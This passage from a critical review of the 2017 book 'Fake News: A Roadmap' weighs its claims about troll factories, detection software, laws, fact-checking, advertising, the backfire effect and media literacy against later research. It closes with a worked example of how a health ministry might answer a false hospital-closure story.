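In Route 9, Averin distinguishes bots from trolls, which he defines as fraudulent accounts run by people. He places both within Russia's wider "information confrontation". Much of his description of the "troll factory" in St Petersburg comes from a former employee's interview with Radio Free Europe. The staff ran thousands of fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook, LiveJournal and VKontakte. The factory operated around the clock, and each employee had to write at least 135 comments in a 12-hour shift.

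Averin says this work gives the impression of many different opinions, and a few lines later that it creates a feeling of consensus. A campaign might attempt both in different places. The figure of 135 comments measures effort, and he gives no measure of results. He writes that trolling "inevitably erodes" readers' ability to tell opinion from news, but cites no evidence.

Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence on one case, the St Petersburg operation's activity on Twitter during the 2016 election. They compared what 1,496 Americans could have seen on Twitter with the same people's answers to repeated surveys. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the operation's accounts. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, who presumably needed little persuading. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes,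 polarisation or voting. The study covers only Twitter and could have missed a small effect, but it makes a large effect there unlikely.

### Can software recognise a false story?

On pages 72 and 73, Althuis and Strand consider machine learning, in which a program learns from examples, as an alternative to human editors and flagging by users. They report that many people think it is the most promising answer. It is cheaper than editors, who could hardly keep up with the volume of posts, and intelligence agencies already use similar methods to find extremist material. But critics said that existing systems were poor at identifying hoaxes and at distinguishing satire from real stories, and that they reflected their designers' subjective decisions.

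The last two objections are closely related. People have to label the examples a program learns from, and the confusion over satire in Route 2 shows how hard this is. A program trained on labels like those would reproduce the same confusion.

Althuis and Strand also ask whether people feel comfortable letting algorithms decide what news they get. If Route 5 is right, algorithms already decide this, so the practical questions are which criteria they should use to rank news and who should be able to inspect those criteria.

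The main example in *Fake News: A Roadmap* is PHEME, a research project funded by the European Union, which the book says is expected to detect "rumours, lies, and misinformation". PHEME worked more indirectly than this description suggests. Journalists picked out rumours from tweets about breaking news, such as the attack on *Charlie Hebdo* in 2015, and the researchers collected the replies. Software then sorted the replies into those that supported the rumour, denied it, questioned it or just commented. A second program used this pattern and other features of the conversation to estimate whether the rumour was true, false or still unverified. The idea was that false rumours tend to attract more doubt.

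Such a system judges a rumour by how people react to it and does not check the facts. It is therefore weakest when a falsehood suits everyone discussing it, as in an echo chamber. Leon Derczynski and colleagues ran an open competition on PHEME's data in 2017. The best entry classified 78% of replies correctly, though most replies were plain comments and so fairly easy to guess. In the task of predicting whether rumours were true, the best entries got 54% right.

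Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language, can do more because they can compare a claim with what they have learned or with the results of a web search. But accuracy alone may not help readers. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans political headlines, some with a verdict from an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people better overall at telling true from false. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT mistakenly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

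Newer models are much more capable, but people are trying to mislead them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that in August 2025 ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers to its test questions, up from 18% a year earlier. One reason was that the chatbots now searched the web and answered every question, whereas before they had often declined. NewsGuard picks claims that are already circulating and words some of its questions to elicit falsehoods, so the figure does not show how often chatbots repeat false claims in ordinary use. NewsGuard also sells its data to AI companies. Still, a chatbot that searches the web can clearly pick up propaganda there.

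### What the students could not have known

The definition of a bot on page 37 includes software that "automatically produces content", but the book never discusses what would happen if that content were good. It doesn't cover machine-written articles, synthetic images or video, or programs that argue with people. Its closest example of fabricated images is the doctored photographs of the 1890s. The term "AI" appears only in the notes and bibliography, in the title of a *Forbes* article. These omissions are understandable, because the word "deepfake" came into use only at the end of 2017, after the students had done most of their work.

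The gap still makes the book less useful now, because the troll factory's quota was a limit on human labour that doesn't apply to a language model. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website linked to a Russian propaganda network before and after it began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found the later articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

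Publishing a lot of content does not guarantee an audience. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its models to write comments and articles, translate text or fix code. It found no sign that its services had meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, and it can see only what people do with its own models. But the St Petersburg operation had similar difficulty reaching people who did not already agree with it.

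Bots that hold conversations may be a more serious concern than bots that post comments. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss the 2024 presidential candidates with a chatbot instructed to favour one of them. The version that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about ten points. These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to take part and to keep talking, and people who encounter a stranger's bot on social media may do neither.

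Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to the individual, the danger one would expect from Route 5, made little difference. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it to fill its answers with information also helped a good deal. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a campaign could spread false information simply by telling its software to be persuasive. This would be fake news under the definition in Route 2, even if nobody had meant to lie.

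## What the book advises, and how its measures have fared

Most of Route 10 is a survey. Althuis and Strand describe what governments, media companies and charities were doing about fake news in 2017, and they raise an objection to nearly every measure. Their own advice is modest:

- An organisation should decide what it wants a response to achieve before choosing how to respond (page 75).
- Schools should keep teaching children to read critically and check sources (page 75).
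- In some cases it may be better not to respond at all (page 77).
- Remedies should not damage free expression or privacy (pages 71 and 77).

At the end of Route 6, on page 46, Haiden also recommends that political institutions recover their "moral integrity" and emphasise accountability over absolute transparency. She says the media should give people a reason to trust them other than their traditional authority, and cites investigative groups such as Bellingcat as examples.

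Few would disagree with Haiden's advice, but it is hard to follow because she does not explain how an institution recovers its integrity. Her evidence on accountability is a study that found governments still publish too little usable data, but that finding is an argument for more transparency. The advice to decide on the aim first is more practical, because a ministry that wants people to keep vaccinating their children needs to answer different stories from one that wants to protect its minister's reputation.

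### How a survey became a set of recommendations

Route 10 describes several laws, reports that critics saw them as a threat to free speech, and suggests on page 76 that governments might "play it safe" and teach critical thinking instead. It does not argue that governments could limit the public's exposure to fake news through regulation, although King's College London's announcement of 28 February 2018 said the researchers had argued this. The announcement correctly reported the advice on silence, including that it applies only in some circumstances.

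The Washington Times (2018) listed legislation and more fact-checking by the media as the book's recommendations, and said technology companies needed more editors and crowdsourcing. It also mentioned that China had used such laws to tighten its control of information, but it left out the objections to editors and crowdsourcing.

Route 10 has headings for the "tools available" to governments, the media and civil society, so a hurried reader could mistake the tools for proposals. Althuis and Strand also say that any lasting solution must involve social media platforms, which is a sort of recommendation, but they find problems with all three ways a platform might act.

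### Laws and government units

The book's main example of a law is a German bill that would fine social media companies up to 50 million euros for failing to delete "openly offensive content". Facebook objected that the bill would make private companies, rather than courts, judge what was illegal. Althuis and Strand also describe Indian police arresting people for inventing stories that might cause communal violence, and China forbidding news outlets to use social media posts as sources without approval.

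The German parliament passed the bill, known as NetzDG, in June 2017. It required large platforms to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint. "Unlawful" referred to existing crimes such as incitement to hatred and defamation, so a false story that involved none of these stayed legal. The book is therefore a little misleading in presenting NetzDG as a response to fake news, though it does say the government aimed to combat hate speech.

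Critics expected companies to delete too much under the German law. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 362 of the 1,704 posts that people reported under it. That does not suggest excessive deletion, although Facebook removed many other posts under its own rules. In 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook 2 million euros for under-reporting complaints. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz later found that posts about refugees became less inflammatory after the law took effect, and that hate crimes against refugees fell slightly where far-right social media use was high, but they did not measure false news. The worry about China proved reasonable. Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss (2019) counted 13 countries that had adopted or proposed similar laws, including Russia and Venezuela, which lack independent courts like Germany's.

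The European Union's Digital Services Act, which replaced most of NetzDG in 2024, does not ban falsehoods either. The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, explain how they moderate posts, and give researchers access to data, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission imposed its first fine under the act, 120 million euros, on X for misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. Officials can apply the act, like the EU's definition of foreign manipulation, without ruling on whether a post is true. American officials still denounced the fine as an attack on free speech.

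Route 10's main example of a government unit is the Global Engagement Center in the US State Department. President Obama created it by executive order in March 2016, mainly to counter terrorist propaganda, and a law he signed that December extended its work to propaganda by foreign states. The book mistakenly says that this law established the centre.

The centre became an example of a problem that Althuis and Strand raise on page 76, whether a government should decide which shifts in opinion are legitimate. It was supposed to deal only with foreign propaganda, but it gave a grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that also rated American news sites for advertisers. In 2023 two conservative outlets and the state of Texas sued the State Department, alleging censorship. Congress let the centre's authority lapse in December 2024, and the office that took over its work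 closed the following April. The dispute was mostly about censorship and produced little evidence on whether the centre had reduced the influence of foreign propaganda.

### Editors, fact-checkers and crowds

Althuis and Strand doubt that platforms should hire editors to vet the news, because of the cost and the volume of posts. They also fear that a powerful editor at Facebook could abuse the position. Facebook had already dismissed the human editors of its trending stories list in 2016.

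Outside fact-checkers make such abuse less likely. The book's example is CrossCheck, in which newsrooms jointly investigated rumours about the 2017 French presidential election. By March it had examined 23 suspect stories and found 17 fake. These figures don't measure how much French news was false, because the journalists chose stories that already looked suspicious. They also don't measure the effect on readers.

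Oscar Barrera and colleagues (2020) tested that effect during the same election. They showed some of their 2,480 French participants Marine Le Pen's misleading claims about immigration, and gave some of that group the correct figures too. The figures improved people's knowledge but did not reduce their support for Le Pen. This supports the book's distinction on page 75 between changing what people believe and changing what they do.

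Crowdsourcing is a cheaper way to identify false stories. The book says that Facebook would attach a warning to a story when enough users flagged it as false. One objection is that organised groups can abuse such a system, as pro-government forces in Syria allegedly did to shut down Facebook pages. Another is that readers may stop checking stories for themselves.

The book leaves out an important step, the review by professional fact-checkers. *Combating Fake News* (Lazer, Baum and colleagues, 2017), the Shorenstein Center's conference report, describes the warnings as a partnership with fact-checking organisations. Users' reports helped to select stories, but the fact-checkers decided whether they were false. A Syrian-style campaign could therefore waste the fact-checkers' time but could not by itself attach a warning to a story.

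The second objection has some support. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made unlabelled false headlines seem more believable. But in 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans, Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) found that warnings reduced belief in labelled false headlines by 28% and willingness to share them by 25%. The effect was smaller but still present among people who distrusted fact-checkers.

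Community Notes, which Twitter began testing in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, works differently from the flagging in the book. A volunteer writes a short note explaining what is wrong with a post, usually with a source, and other volunteers rate it. The software publishes the note only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past find it helpful. A large group of like-minded users therefore cannot get a note published on their own, whereas they could decide the outcome in a system that only counted complaints.

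The same rule makes the system slow, and most notes never appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by nearly half once a post had a note. But posts get most of their attention early, so notes reduced total reposts by only about 12%. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system. This saves money and addresses some complaints about bias, but the two methods would probably work better together, since volunteers often cite fact-checkers in their notes.

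### Following the money

The book says false news will persist as long as it pays. Its example is Jestin Coler, an American who owned several invented news sites and, according to page 74, earned between $10,000 and $30,000 a month from advertising. This range is only Coler's own estimate. He did not give National Public Radio his accounts, but said that reports of other owners making such sums applied to him too. *Disinformation and democracy* (Butcher, 2019), a paper for a Brussels think tank, repeats the upper figure as proof of how profitable disinformation can be.

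Althuis and Strand identify the incentive but propose nothing to remove it, and move on to what readers can do. *Combatting fake news* (2017), an analysis for MeCCSA, a British association of media scholars, had already gone further. Of the 78 submissions to the parliamentary inquiry that it analysed, 30 proposed changes to news organisations, 27 favoured education and only 12 dealt with advertising. It nevertheless concluded that action on advertising would bring the quickest success, because no respectable company wants its brand beside an invented story.

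That was too optimistic. Wajeeha Ahmad and colleagues (2024) examined advertising from 2019 to 2021 and found that companies in many industries were still advertising on misinformation sites. Automated systems placed many of the advertisements, and most of the managers surveyed did not know where their company's advertisements appeared. Coordinated action has since become legally risky in the United States. An advertisers' group that set common standards for harmful content closed in 2024, days after X sued it, accusing it of organising a boycott. Individual companies can still choose where they advertise, but they first need to find out where their advertisements appear.

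### Does a correction make things worse?

The advice to consider silence rests on two claims on pages 76 and 77. The first is that a correction can entrench a false belief, which researchers call the backfire effect. The second is that repeating a falsehood, even to deny it, makes it more familiar and so more believable.

In their notes, Althuis and Strand cite Lazer and colleagues for the first claim and an unpublished paper by the political scientist Emily Thorson for the second. Lazer and colleagues made both claims, but they wanted researchers and journalists to make the truth "louder" and did not recommend silence.

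Thorson's results also give little support for staying silent. *Evidence-based recommendations for journalists*, a summary of her research, describes how she asked a sample of 1,000 Americans 13 factual questions about government policy and then showed them the right answers. A month later, their average score had risen from 7.4 to 8.9. She reports no comparison group that wasn't shown the answers, so some of the gain may have come from taking the test twice, but there is no sign of general harm.

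The idea of the backfire effect comes from five experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran with American undergraduates in 2005 and 2006. In two of them, a correction strengthened the false belief among the people most inclined to hold it. For example, conservatives who read that Iraq had possessed no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had.

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. Early results, which Poynter (2016) reported that November, covered 8,100 people and 36 issues, and only the Iraq question produced a backfire. These results were public before the students began work, though the Harvard conference had missed or discounted them too. The final version had more than 10,100 participants and 52 issues, and none of its corrections backfired. In December 2017 Facebook stopped putting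 red flags on disputed stories, partly because it thought they might entrench beliefs.

Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, now considers the backfire effect extremely rare. Scientists rarely argue so plainly against the popular version of their own best-known finding, which makes his correction more convincing.

The claim about repetition has also found little support. It seems most plausible for stories that people first hear about through the correction. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, therefore used obscure claims in three experiments with 1,718 people. A week later, people who had seen only the correction believed the false claims no more than people who had seen nothing. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*,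 also failed to replicate an earlier study in which repeating vaccine myths had increased belief in them. An eye-tracking study, *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025), found that reminding people of the false claim helped them remember the correction.

One exception matters to governments. Denying something nobody has alleged may backfire if people have reason to distrust the denial, though the evidence is mixed. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, gave 1,156 people invented news reports over three experiments. One report said that a footballer had been left out of a match and that this was not because of a failed drug test. Such denials generally did no harm. But the third experiment included some that people had reason to distrust, such as one from a government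 spokesperson about a budget deficit. These made participants more likely to give the denied cause when they answered in their own words, but not when they used rating scales.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported on an analysis of 20 experiments, with 6,878 participants, in which corrections usually worked only partly. Their effects also fade. Nyhan points out that more Americans accepted that Barack Obama was born in the United States after he released his full birth certificate in 2011, but the gain had disappeared by the following year. Corrections also often fail to reach people who read the false story, as Althuis and Strand warn on page 76. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a false article that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check. This problem has proved a much better reason to doubt corrections than the backfire effect.

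A longer conversation may do more than a short correction. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. The chatbot answered each person's particular arguments, and confidence in the theory fell by about a fifth on average. The effect lasted at least two months. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that contrary facts entrench people in their beliefs, though the participants had agreed to listen.

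### Can schools teach people to spot falsehoods?

Althuis and Strand prefer education partly because it is harder to misuse than a law or an algorithm, but they cite no trial showing that it works. They also speculate on page 75 that society may be more media literate than ever, simply because fake news has received so much attention.

The early trials gave mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) showed people a short list of tips for recognising false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 27% in an American sample and by 18% among educated Indians online, but had no measurable effect in a rural part of northern India. Sumitra Badrinathan (2021) gave people in the Indian state of Bihar an hour of in-person training and also found no general improvement.

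Longer courses have worked better. Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues (2025) studied more than 13,500 pupils in Bihar, some of whom took four classes over several months. These pupils became better at recognising false health information and were still better at it four months later. Their parents improved too. This is probably the best evidence so far for the book's advice on schools, and it suggests that a poster or a single lesson is not enough.

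Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks and media literacy tips on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that these measures made people more sceptical of true statements as well as false ones. A course that teaches only suspicion could worsen the distrust that Haiden describes in Route 6, so pupils also need practice in recognising reliable reports.

### A false story with few readers

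Suppose a health ministry finds an invented report on an obscure website claiming that the ministry plans to close a small town's hospital. About 500 people have read the report.

Under the book's advice, the ministry would first decide what a response should achieve. Protecting its reputation is a poor reason to respond to a story with 500 readers, but making sure that patients keep their appointments is a good one. The ministry would then check whether the story is affecting anyone. The book is right that this is usually hard to establish, but here the ministry can ask the hospital whether patients are calling or cancelling. A response would pose little problem for free expression if the ministry only stated its own plans, but a large one if it demanded that the website delete the report.

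Finally, *Fake News: A Roadmap* would have the ministry consider whether a correction might do more harm than good. Based on the book's evidence from 2017, the ministry should probably say nothing, because a denial could entrench believers and spread the story to others. The fear of entrenching believers is now largely gone, and the fear of spreading the story is weaker. If patients are worried, the ministry should answer them.

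The ministry should still avoid a national press conference. Suppose that 50 of the 500 readers believe the report, and that a televised denial reaches two million people. If one viewer in a thousand distrusts the ministry enough to conclude that the story must be true, the denial creates 2,000 believers to correct 50. Experiments with one or two thousand participants could not detect an effect this small. They also do not measure what happens when journalists and rival politicians pick up the story. Prike and colleagues themselves accept that leaving a new falsehood alone may sometimes be sensible, to avoid amplifying it.

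It is better to respond locally. The hospital can put a notice on its website and brief its receptionists, and its doctors can talk to the town's newspaper, since patients may trust them more than the ministry. The notice should state the rumour plainly, say it is false, and explain what is happening to the hospital's budget. The hospital should repeat the notice if the calls continue, because the effect of one correction will fade. If the story reaches national audiences, the ministry can use the same facts in a wider reply.

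All of this assumes that the ministry has no plan to close the hospital. If it is considering closure, it should say so, because people who catch it in a false denial will have good reason to doubt its later denials, even when they are true.
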